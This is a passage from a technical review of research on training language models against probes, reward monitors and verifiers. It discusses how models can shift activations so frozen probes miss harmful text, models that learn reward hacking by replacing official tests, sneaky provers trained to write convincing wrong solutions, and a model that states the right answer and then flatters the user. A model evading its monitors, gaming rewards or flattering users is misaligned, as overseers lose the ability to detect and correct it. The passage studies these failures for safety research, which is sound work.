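After the shift, the alarm threshold of 0 flags nothing. But every harmful answer still scores above every harmless one, so the AUC remains 1, and moving the threshold to −4 restores perfect detection.

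The harmfulness experiments use a loss of max(0, 1 + z) for a token with score z, so a token with the average harmful score of 2 adds 3 to the loss before the shift. After the shift, every score is −1 or lower, so the total probe loss is zero even if the model writes the same harmful text as before.

Gradient training finds this solution easily. Every token that scores above −1 pushes the activations along −w, and adding −4w/|w|² to every activation lowers every score by 4. Harmless tokens already have zero loss, so they produce no opposing gradient. The penalty for changing the model's ordinary predictions need not produce one either, because the later layers are also training and can learn to compensate for a constant shift.

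The frozen runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* followed this pattern. Refitting the probe cancels the shift because the new boundary is at −4, so the average harmful answer scores 2 again and its loss returns to 3. Refitting also cancels a rotation of the activations, as long as the labelled harmful and harmless answers stay separable. To keep the loss low, the model has to write answers that resemble the harmless examples or encode harmfulness in a way that the refitted probe can't detect. The falling harm scores suggest that the models mostly did the former. But refitting does not rule out encodings like the parity example, which no linear probe can read, and in a small artificial network, a frequently refitted linear probe still could detect almost nothing at its layer by the end.

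### What the fresh probes were reading

The fresh probes are the main evidence that the trained models remained readable, but the AUCs in the table come from a fixed dataset of answers that the trained models did not write. The researchers also tested on other data, including the fine-tuning prompts, but the original model wrote the answers to those prompts. Fresh probes on the warm-retrained models had AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on those answers.

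These tests show that a trained model still encodes harmfulness in text it is given to read, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers the model still writes. If training had changed how the model represents its own harmful answers but not how it represents other people's, the refitted probe and the fresh probe could both miss the change, because both learn from the same kind of labelled text. Testing for this would require labelling the trained model's own answers and scoring a fresh probe on them. That would be hard for the safest models, which write few harmful answers, but easier for the Llama model with a harm score of 0.22.

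Each AUC in the table is also from the best-performing layer. The shorter study found that a fresh probe still separated harmful from harmless activations at every layer. The longer one found the same for most layers, but in the reinitialised runs the two became harder to separate at some later layers. A developer who has to choose a layer in advance might get a lower AUC than the table shows.

The refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, but this angle may exaggerate how much the models changed their encoding of harm. Activations have so many dimensions that very different directions can separate the same two groups. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to the same unchanged model, using different samples of comments, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. The models and probes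 differ between the two papers, so this comparison is rough. A better baseline would be the angle between two harmfulness probes fitted to the original model on different samples.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against dishonesty probes on 16 of its layers. The evaluation tested whether the model, under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked plainly. For example, one pressure prompt demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe per layer and to 75% with the best tool. The answers stayed coherent, so this result is cleaner than the harmfulness result.

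Readability is less certain here. Fresh probes had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of lies used to fit them. On the pressure test, a fresh probe reached only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. The probes were much weaker on the data where honesty improved, mostly because they were already weak there before training. In other work on deception, Wehner and Fritz cite experiments by Cundy and Gleave (2025) in which training with lie detectors led to either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

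### Thresholds can fail without any pressure on the probe

The researchers fine-tuned four refitted Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and all four lost the safety that the harmfulness probes had produced. One model's harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama chat model's score barely changed (0.11 to 0.12). The probe training had evidently not removed the ability to give harmful answers. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the further fine-tuning overrode a small update to a model that had no underlying refusal behavior.

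Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals of standard chat models, so researchers can test how a frozen probe performs when nobody trains against it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data, such as general instructions, programming tasks and school mathematics. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

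The probes read each request at two places. At one of them, the last token of the request itself, the frozen probes worked as well as before. Their AUC was at least 0.9987 in every version, and with the old threshold they missed at most 3% of harmful requests.

The other was the last token before the answer begins, after the formatting that chat software adds to each request. Here the AUC never fell below 0.981, but in the versions with weakened refusals, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. So even without any training against the probe, an alarm can fail much as in the shift example.

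Unlike in the shift example, harmless requests kept their scores, and only the scores of harmful requests moved towards them. In the frozen-probe runs described earlier, both groups moved together. In the versions with weakened refusals, the gap between the two average scores shrank to a median of 0.53 times its original size, and the scores became 1.3 times as spread out.

Cao and colleagues checked whether the change was specific to harm by freezing another probe, which judged whether a request was long or short for its class. At the token just before the answer, this probe kept 72% of its original separation between the two groups where refusals held and 58% where they weakened. The harmfulness probe kept 87% and 38% respectively. Some of the change is therefore general drift at that token, but the harmfulness score followed refusals much more closely.

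In these models, a lower harmfulness score just before the answer was associated with more harmful compliance. One request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 on a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. After fine-tuning on general instructions, Llama 3.1 answered the request and the score fell to 0.52. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it still refused and the score was 1.01. A developer who trained a model to lower this score could therefore make it less likely to refuse. This shows why where a probe is applied matters as much as the label it was fitted on. The harmfulness experiments avoid this problem because their probes are applied to the answer, not the request.

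### A toxicity penalty on fixed text

Wehner and Fritz used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, without safety training, because the chat version rarely writes anything toxic. The model had to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier judged which responses were toxic. They trained each probe on 500 responses labelled this way, using the average activation at layer 20 as its input.

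The table shows one run per condition, with toxicity measured on 100 comments. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic. Wehner and Fritz fitted the held-out probes before training and the fresh ones afterwards.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
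| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences from the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The supervised method trains the model to predict 10,000 comments from the same source and adds a penalty from a frozen probe to the loss, with strength λ. Wehner and Fritz intend this for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. With ten probes, the penalty uses one at a time in rotation.

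The supervised toxicity experiment applies the penalty to fixed comments, so the model can lower the penalty only by changing its activations to make those comments look less toxic. Any improvement in the model's own responses has to come as a side effect. The harmfulness experiments instead scored answers that the model had just written, so better answers could lower the loss.

The improvement was only three responses out of 100 (38% versus 35%), well within the noise for a test of that size. Wehner and Fritz also tried penalties up to 1,000 times stronger, with three ways of combining ten probes. The share of toxic responses ranged from 32% to 42%, with no steady decline as λ rose, compared with 40% without a penalty. If the model was lowering the penalty by shifting its activations, a stronger penalty would probably not help much.

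The AUCs are weak evidence that the model mildly evaded the probe used in training. When training used one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.032 lower than without the penalty, while the AUC of held-out probes was 0.010 lower and that of fresh probes was slightly higher. These differences are small for a single run. Wehner and Fritz set a threshold for each probe before training but report only AUC afterwards, which can't show whether a probe's scores shifted relative to its threshold. Their results therefore don't show how many toxic responses the probes would have caught at the old thresholds.

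### Why preference training kept toxicity readable

In the preference method, the original model writes the responses and the probe only ranks them. With ten probes, the ranking uses their average probability. The loss for a pair, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the original model's probability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start, π equals π₀, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training makes the chosen response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

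Training the model on one probe's preferences reduced toxic responses from 23% to 14%. Training it on the text classifier's preferences reduced them to 11%, but the classifier had an advantage because it also graded the final responses. Wehner and Fritz were surprised by how training affected new probes' ability to detect toxicity. New probes reached an AUC of 0.926 when the model had been trained on one probe's preferences and 0.992 when it had been trained on those of ten probes, but only 0.770 when it had been trained on the classifier's.

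Their explanation is that preference training requires the model to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, which encourages it to keep the features that a probe detects if the probe chose the responses. They argue that a text classifier's choices don't have this effect because the model has no access to the representations behind the classifier's judgements.

The last step does not follow from the loss, which contains only the probabilities of texts, not probe scores or activations. The loss has the same form regardless of what ranked the responses, and the model is never shown why the probe scored one response higher. If having to distinguish the two responses preserves the relevant features, training on pairs ranked by the classifier should preserve them too.

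The form of the loss explains why the model gained nothing by evading the probe. The probe ranked the original model's responses before training and was never run on the changed model, whereas in reinforcement learning on a probe's score, the probe keeps scoring new responses. Shifting the activations therefore would not have altered any of the pairs. The same is true of the classifier's pairs, so the form of the loss cannot explain why readability differed between the two methods.

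A weaker version of the explanation may still be right. The probe's ranking depends on a feature the model already encodes linearly at layer 20, so the model might learn to follow the ranking by using that feature. The text classifier may respond to other properties of the text, and learning to follow it might require larger changes. Fine-tuning Gemma on rankings from a probe fitted to a different language model could test this. If toxicity still remained readable in Gemma, the match between the ranking and Gemma's own features would not be the reason.

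The gap between 0.770 and 0.926 could also be due to chance. If the AUCs come from about 100 responses, as the toxicity figures do, the classifier-trained model contributed only about 11 toxic ones. The standard error of its fresh probes' AUC would be nearly 0.09, so the gap would be less than two standard errors. The probes were also applied to each model's own responses, which differ after training, so some models may have written toxic responses that were easier to recognise. Running every model over the same labelled responses would remove that difference, and repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much of the gap is noise.

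Wehner and Fritz note that they cannot tell, even if the high AUCs hold up, whether training on probe preferences removed toxic reasoning or left it in place and detectable behind politer responses.

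## Using a probe's score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, unlike in Wehner and Fritz's preference training, the probe keeps scoring new responses as the model changes. Training can therefore find responses that score well for the wrong reasons, even though no gradient passes through the probe.

### What the policy gradient leaves out

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes the text y in response to a prompt, and let R(y) be the reward for that text. Training tries to raise the expected reward

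J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y)

Suppose for now that R(y) does not depend on θ. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

where E is the average over texts that the model writes. This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, one samples some texts, multiplies each text's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. The reward enters only as a number, so a probe can supply it without anyone computing the probe's derivative. Most methods also subtract the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, which reduces noise. A response then becomes more likely if it beats that average and less likely if it falls short.

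If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, its score s(y, θ) depends on the parameters as well as the text, and the full gradient has two terms:

E[s(y, θ) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇_θ s(y, θ)]

The term on the right is direct pressure, which changes a text's score without changing the text. The harmfulness experiments applied direct pressure by sending gradients through the probe. Policy-gradient methods drop the right-hand term and keep only the one on the left, which is indirect pressure.

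Suppose a small parameter change v moves the activations, but later layers compensate so that every text keeps its probability. Then v · ∇log π_θ(y) = 0 for every text y, so without direct pressure the update has no component along v. A constant shift of the activations, like the one that defeats a frozen probe, can be a change of this kind. The reward doesn't push the model toward such a change, though training could still drift into it.

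### The pressure that remains

Indirect pressure favours any text that receives an above-average reward, whatever the reason. Suppose a model can answer a question in the three ways below, and the reward is 1 unless the probe flags the answer as false. The last column gives the policy gradient when each answer has its own logit and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To get this gradient, we subtract the average reward, which is 0.35 here, from the answer's reward and multiply the result by the answer's probability.

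| Answer | Probability | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30% | 1 | +0.195 |
| False, and the probe catches it | 65% | 0 | −0.228 |
| False, and the probe misses it | 5% | 1 | +0.033 |

Training reinforces true answers six times as strongly as undetected false ones, only because the model already writes true answers six times as often. If the model started with 1% true answers and 5% undetected false ones, training would reinforce the false ones five times as strongly as the true ones. Real models share parameters between answers, so the numbers would differ, but the behaviour that starts out more common would still have an advantage.

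### Scoring the text with a frozen copy

Developers can also remove the score's dependence on θ by feeding each response to a copy of the model from before training, with parameters θ₀, and applying the probe to the copy's activations. The reward is then s(y, θ₀). Since θ₀ never changes, the direct term is zero, and a change in the trained model's activations can affect the reward only by changing what the model writes.

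This doesn't help when the original model would also represent a false answer as true, because the copy gives that answer the same high score. It also doesn't prevent the model's representations from drifting during training, so probes may still fail on the trained model.

### How RLFR works

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and call the method RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. It works as follows:

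1. **Locate claims.** The model answers a factual question at length. A probe marks the groups of words that make a checkable claim, such as a name or a date.
2. **Flag claims.** Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. **Intervene.** In a separate context, the model receives a flagged claim, decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation. It does this 32 times for each claim.
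4. **Check the text.** The original Gemma judges each continuation. An illegible or badly formatted one gets a reward of −0.2. One that lacks substance, or that mentions the checking procedure, gets 0.
5. **Score the rest.** One probe grades corrections and another grades retractions, both from the frozen copy's activations. Each estimates the chance that the continuation properly resolves the false claim. Retractions are easier, so their scores count for only 65% as much.
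6. **Update the model.** Continuations that beat the average for their claim become more likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, searched the web to check claims and graded more than 600,000 corrections and retractions by the original Gemma. The probes were trained on these verdicts, and both reward probes had an AUC of 0.88. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

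### What the 58% reduction consists of

The main result is a 58% reduction in false claims, as judged by Gemini on questions kept out of training. This figure includes the effect of using the reward probes to pick the best of 32 interventions. The table breaks down the reduction, using averages over three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
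| Trained model without interventions | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Interventions inserted into the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Net of the false claims they resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points come from a change in what the model writes unaided. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not improve by making fewer claims. The 35 points come from the model making fewer new errors after an intervention appears in its answer, perhaps because it stops building on the earlier mistake or becomes more cautious.

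The original model, with the same monitoring and its own inserted interventions, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so a little over half of the headline reduction required no reinforcement learning. Training made the interventions much better. With a single attempt per claim, the share of detected errors that the model properly corrected rose from about 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted from 13% to 36%.

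But the trained model also almost never maintains a true claim that the monitor flags by mistake, whereas the original model did so 29% to 44% of the time. The reward rules give no credit for maintaining a claim, and the reward probes were trained only on interventions on false claims. The monitor wrongly flags about one true claim per answer, so the trained model retracts or "corrects" about one true claim per answer. The 58% figure is net of these errors.

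Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades, so an error that it fails to detect would not show up in either the reward or the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Whether the probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on the trained model's own activations. The two monitoring probes, which locate and flag claims, had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.61. When interventions appeared in the answer, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.56. Calculated from the paper's counts, recall for the original model was 0.62 in both settings, so it fell only slightly after training.

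This was the easier test, because the monitoring probes' scores never entered the reward. Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes by using them to pick the best of 32 interventions, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The trained model properly corrected about 23% of detected errors either way, and properly retracted 32% or 33%. The paper describes this as a test of a single training run, but its full results list three, and in each the rates differed by less than one percentage point between the two sets of activations.

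The probes therefore still worked after about 360 training steps. In a post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire concludes that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. The experiment can't show this, because the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so a change in representations alone would have earned no reward. It does show that the side effects of this training were too small to make the probes unreliable.

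The training was also gentle, with a low learning rate and a penalty on large changes in the model's predictions. The rate of proper corrections was still rising at the last step, so RLFR may have stopped before true quality began to fall, as it eventually did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation could change the result, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point".

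### When good behaviour is hard to find

Most tasks also have a reward of their own, and cheating may be the easiest way to get it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies this with a four-billion-parameter model that writes code. A flaw in the grading lets the model replace the official tests with its own, a form of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in all ten training runs.

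The researchers then added a penalty whenever a probe flagged an answer. The probe had been trained on examples of deception from other tasks, and it read the activations of the model being trained, not those of a frozen copy. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this failure. The reward is 3 for passing the tests plus 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flagged answer loses 3. Let p be the share of problems that an honest attempt solves, r the share of hacks that the probe catches, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. If all the code compiles, the average rewards are

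honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3f

hack: 0.5 + 3 − 3r

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward than hacking only when p + r − f > 1. On a test set of coding answers, this probe caught 51% of the hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other answers, so honest attempts would have to succeed on more than 59% of problems. The model solved about 20% at the start and about 35% by the time hacking usually broke out. Hacking earned more reward from the start, before the model had learned anything about the probe.

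Another probe, fitted on hacks from three earlier runs of the same task, caught about 92% of hacks with a false-alarm rate near 6%. At those rates, honest attempts earn more reward than hacking once the model can solve 14% of problems. Using this probe prevented hacking in every repeat of those three runs and suppressed hacking in seven new runs.

The same difference may explain why results looked more encouraging in a preliminary version of the benchmark, which Wong and colleagues published as a blog post in 2025. In that version, a penalty from a probe that was only about 80% accurate during training prevented hacking in all three runs, and a minority of runs in the wider benchmark showed signs of evasion. That probe, too, was trained on reward hacks on coding problems.

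Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start, only 60% of runs ended in hacking. The inequality can't explain this, because without a monitor a successful hack always earns at least as much reward as an honest attempt. Training probably reinforced frequent honest successes before the model found the hack.

Wong and colleagues also tested a task closer to RLFR, writing short biographies of famous people. The reward weighted the amount of detail twice as heavily as its accuracy. Unmonitored training cut the share of supported claims from 23% to 11%. The share ended at 10% with a penalty from a hallucination probe, and at 11% with an improved version of the method. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its test data but about 30% of those that emerged during training.

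In RLFR, by contrast, extra claims earned no reward, and the model could always get a fairly good reward by admitting doubt. It learned to do this quickly. By step 60, it properly retracted about half of the errors that the monitor caught, up from 13%. The biography experiment also used a smaller model and a less accurate probe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having an easy honest option. Easier subjects did not help the probe method in that experiment either.

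### When training pushes too hard

Wong and colleagues also compared the probe's scores for the same text using the trained model's activations and the original model's. Under the standard penalty, scores from the trained model's activations were 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models first exploited mistakes that the probe already made on the original activations. The activations drifted later, once hacking had become common.

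The policy gradient neither directly rewards nor prevents such drift. Every update that changes the text also changes the activations. If an update happens to lower the probe's scores for hacks, later hacks earn more reward, and training reinforces them along with whatever produced them. This mechanism is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A frozen copy would break the cycle, because the drift would no longer affect the reward.

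Discarding the flagged answers instead of penalising them eliminated the drift, although some runs still learned hacks that the probe missed. Stronger penalties prevented more hacking but tended to cause more drift. In the harshest setting, where the penalty was twice the usual size and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into writing only incorrect answers. The scores of the probe that suppressed hacking still drifted by 0.32 in the seven new runs, so good behaviour at the end of training did not mean the probe was intact.

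Changes in the text can also mislead tools that had no part in training. In runs that used a language model as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points over training, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34 points on the same answers. This somewhat supports the guess that reinforcement learning may defeat many tools at once, though the evidence concerns judges that read text, not probes.

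Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) show that a probe reward can fail suddenly in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford. They trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, where a program can check every answer. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUC of 0.98, whether the answer would be correct. They then used the probe's score as the only reward.

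| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Accuracy barely changed for the first 40 steps, so someone who stopped there might have thought the reward harmless. The number of steps in RLFR therefore doesn't by itself show that its reward is safe. The two experiments are hard to compare step by step, because the Stanford project used a learning rate ten times as high on a model about 24 times smaller. Its probe also read a copy of the model that was not fully frozen, because it was reloaded from the latest version each round.

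### Whether a higher score means a better outcome

The arithmetic probe failed because it had partly learned to recognise a style. In its training data, correct answers tended to follow reasoning with stock phrases such as "step by step". In another run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the share of responses with at least three such phrases rose to 100%, compared with 15% under ordinary training on the program's verdicts. The correlation between these phrases and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. A frozen copy would not have helped, because the misleading signal was in the text.

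Before using the probe's score as a reward, Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether adding the probe's direction to the activations changed accuracy. It had no more effect than adding a random direction. After training on the probe's score, adding the probe's direction gave an accuracy 8 points higher than adding a random one, which they interpret as the direction becoming a cause of correct answers. But with about 97 examples per condition, the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points, so it could easily be noise.

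Even a reliable result from adding a direction to the model's activations as it writes would not settle whether the probe's score is a good reward. Training on a reward changes which texts the model tends to write, so the reward works only if the texts that training can find to raise the score are also better texts.

Multiplying the probe's score by the program's verdict avoided the collapse, because a wrong answer could then receive a reward of at most 0.1. But final accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 60.7% for the verdict alone, so the probe added little. This remedy also requires a reliable check of the outcome, which developers usually lack when they turn to a probe. RLFR's legibility and substance checks rule out some bad text, but they don't check whether a correction is true.

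Researchers can test a probe's score with less compute by using it to choose among finished responses before training on it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) did this for Octo, a robot-control model, using features from a sparse autoencoder. The features tracked the phases of a task and, in a small pilot, were associated with success. The experimenters then sampled several movement sequences and carried out the one with the highest feature score.

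This reranking raised the feature score well above that of randomly chosen sequences but did not improve the robot's performance. The robot succeeded in one of four simulated episodes, the same as with random choice. A hand-designed sampler succeeded in three, and Octo without reranking succeeded in all four. Four episodes are too few to measure the harm, and no training took place, so the experiment did not test whether activations drift. It does show that a feature can be associated with success and easy to increase without being a useful target.

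Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The arithmetic probe passed easily, raising accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0% when it chose the best of 16 responses, but then failed as a reward. Choosing among 16 responses can select one that the probe scores too highly only if the 16 include one, whereas reinforcement learning makes such responses more common at every step.

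## Written reasoning and the verifiers retrained to check it

An inspection tool can also be a language model, called a verifier, that checks what another model writes. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Rewarding a model for text the verifier can check may make the text clearer to everyone, but it may also produce text that suits only that verifier. Researchers retrain the verifier between rounds of training partly to prevent this.

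### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic design. A powerful network, the prover, sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker network, the verifier, which then answers the question. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier assigns to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

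The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning some prover can convince it whenever the correct answer is yes, and sound, meaning no prover can convince it when the correct answer is no.

Whether the game leads there depends on which player chooses its strategy first. In the simplest task that Anil and colleagues studied, the prover receives a 0 or a 1, and the verifier has to determine whether it is a 1. The prover can send "0" or "1" only if it matches the bit it received, but it can always send any of several blank messages.

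If the verifier chooses first, its best rule is to answer yes only to the message "1". If it also accepted a blank message, the prover would send one after seeing a 0. Under the best rule, the prover does best by sending "1" whenever it can, and every answer is correct. This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first, taking the other's best response into account. Anil and colleagues prove that, if a complete and sound verifier is possible and the verifier commits before it sees the question, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound.

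If the prover chooses first, it does best by revealing nothing. Suppose the verifier's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, and zeros and ones are equally common. A prover whose messages reveal the number has a loss of 0.01 on ones and 4.6 on zeros, or 2.3 on average. A prover that always sends the same blank message leaves the verifier at 50% and has a loss of 0.69.

If both networks choose their strategies at once, the good solution is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the messages. In that second equilibrium, as with interlocked explainers, neither network can improve the result by changing alone. Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, and training reached the good solution on this task.

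They did not take high accuracy during training as proof of success, because a verifier can score well by recognising some incidental feature of the prover's messages. To test for this, they froze the trained verifier and then trained the prover further, or optimised the messages directly, to get a "yes". The verifier still rejected every false claim in the task with zeros and ones. In another task, where the prover tells the verifier where to look for a coloured plus sign in an image, it rejected at least 99%. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables call these figures precision, but the text also calls them specificity, which must be right, since a verifier with perfect recall can't have zero precision.)

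### Maths solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the game to language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The task was grade-school maths problems with known answers, including 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. The prover and the verifier trained on separate halves of the problems. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round works as follows:

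1. Train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a prover with reinforcement learning. A prompt gives it either a helpful role, which calls for correct solutions, or a sneaky role, which calls for convincing but incorrect ones.
3. Add the new solutions to the training data for the next verifier.

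Both networks restart from their original parameters each round, so only the data carry over. In the terms used for probes, the verifier is frozen within a round and reinitialised between rounds.

The reward depends on how far a solution's verifier score is above or below the average for the same problem and role. The table gives the reward for a solution 0.5 above the average and for any solution below it.

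| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 0.5 above average | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect, score 0.5 above average | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score below average | −1 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution in the helpful role therefore gets a lower reward than a mildly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, which worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed such different styles that the verifier could predict correctness from style without checking the maths. Under that reward, a very small classifier could distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training. Under the main reward, its AUC approached 1 in the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last.

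The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows a sneaky solution from the first round that is correct until it multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A solution from the third round has no arithmetic errors, but it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, which makes her father 75.

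The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with newly trained sneaky provers. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable until round 4.

Training also became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. In one solution to the problem about Shawna, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts" and ended with "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

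### Human judges outside the loop

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 paid contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. The contractors gave almost 16,000 judgements. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and never learned whether they had judged correctly. Their verdicts did not affect the training of either network, so the prover could not adapt to them. If the prover had only learned to exploit the verifier's quirks, its scores could have risen without its solutions becoming easier for people to judge.

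For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It was the best at maths, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and largely unintelligible, even when they were correct. The human judges became slower at checking them and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions.

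Over the rounds of the prover-verifier game, the judges became faster and more accurate at checking helpful solutions. By the end, they could check these solutions as well as the original prover's. The game therefore kept solutions as readable as they were at the start while the prover got better at maths. However, it improved the prover's accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone did, a shortfall that researchers call the legibility tax.

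Kirchner and colleagues left out problems for which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. If they did this separately for each prover, more accurate provers would tend to be evaluated on harder problems. That could exaggerate how much legibility fell under correctness-only training and understate how much it improved during the game.

Evidence from an earlier pilot is much weaker, because it had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. They also judged solutions from a prover whose only reward was the verifier's score. Retraining had made the verifiers in that experiment harder to fool, but the judges did not become significantly more accurate. Retraining the verifier may therefore not be enough to make text clearer to people, though the pilot can't establish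 this.

The human test measured whether people could check a solution, not whether the solution described how the model had found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two tasks, so that one model reasons freely and another turns the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026) propose such a method in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness, then freeze it and train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. Because the solver is frozen, training for readability can't reduce its accuracy. But the translator did not solve the problem, so its text is better evidence about the answer than about how the solver reached it.

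### Reasoning that lets a simulator predict behaviour

A different approach rewards a model's reasoning when it helps a reader predict what the model would do in another situation. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, mostly use multiple-choice questions with an added cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The cues used in training changed the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, about 35% of the time, and its reasoning often did not mention them.

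Another language model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. Hase and Potts then run the model without the cue to check the prediction. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites the reasoning to state openly how the cue influenced the answer, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful version and less likely to produce the misleading one.

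The simulator in this cooperative loop follows a prompt and is never trained, so it and the model are less likely to develop a private code. The model's actual behaviour, not the simulator, also determines which prediction is correct. The reasoning could still become tuned to the simulator's existing tendencies.

Training does not stop the model from following the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model reasons that eating it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its answer to agree with the user.

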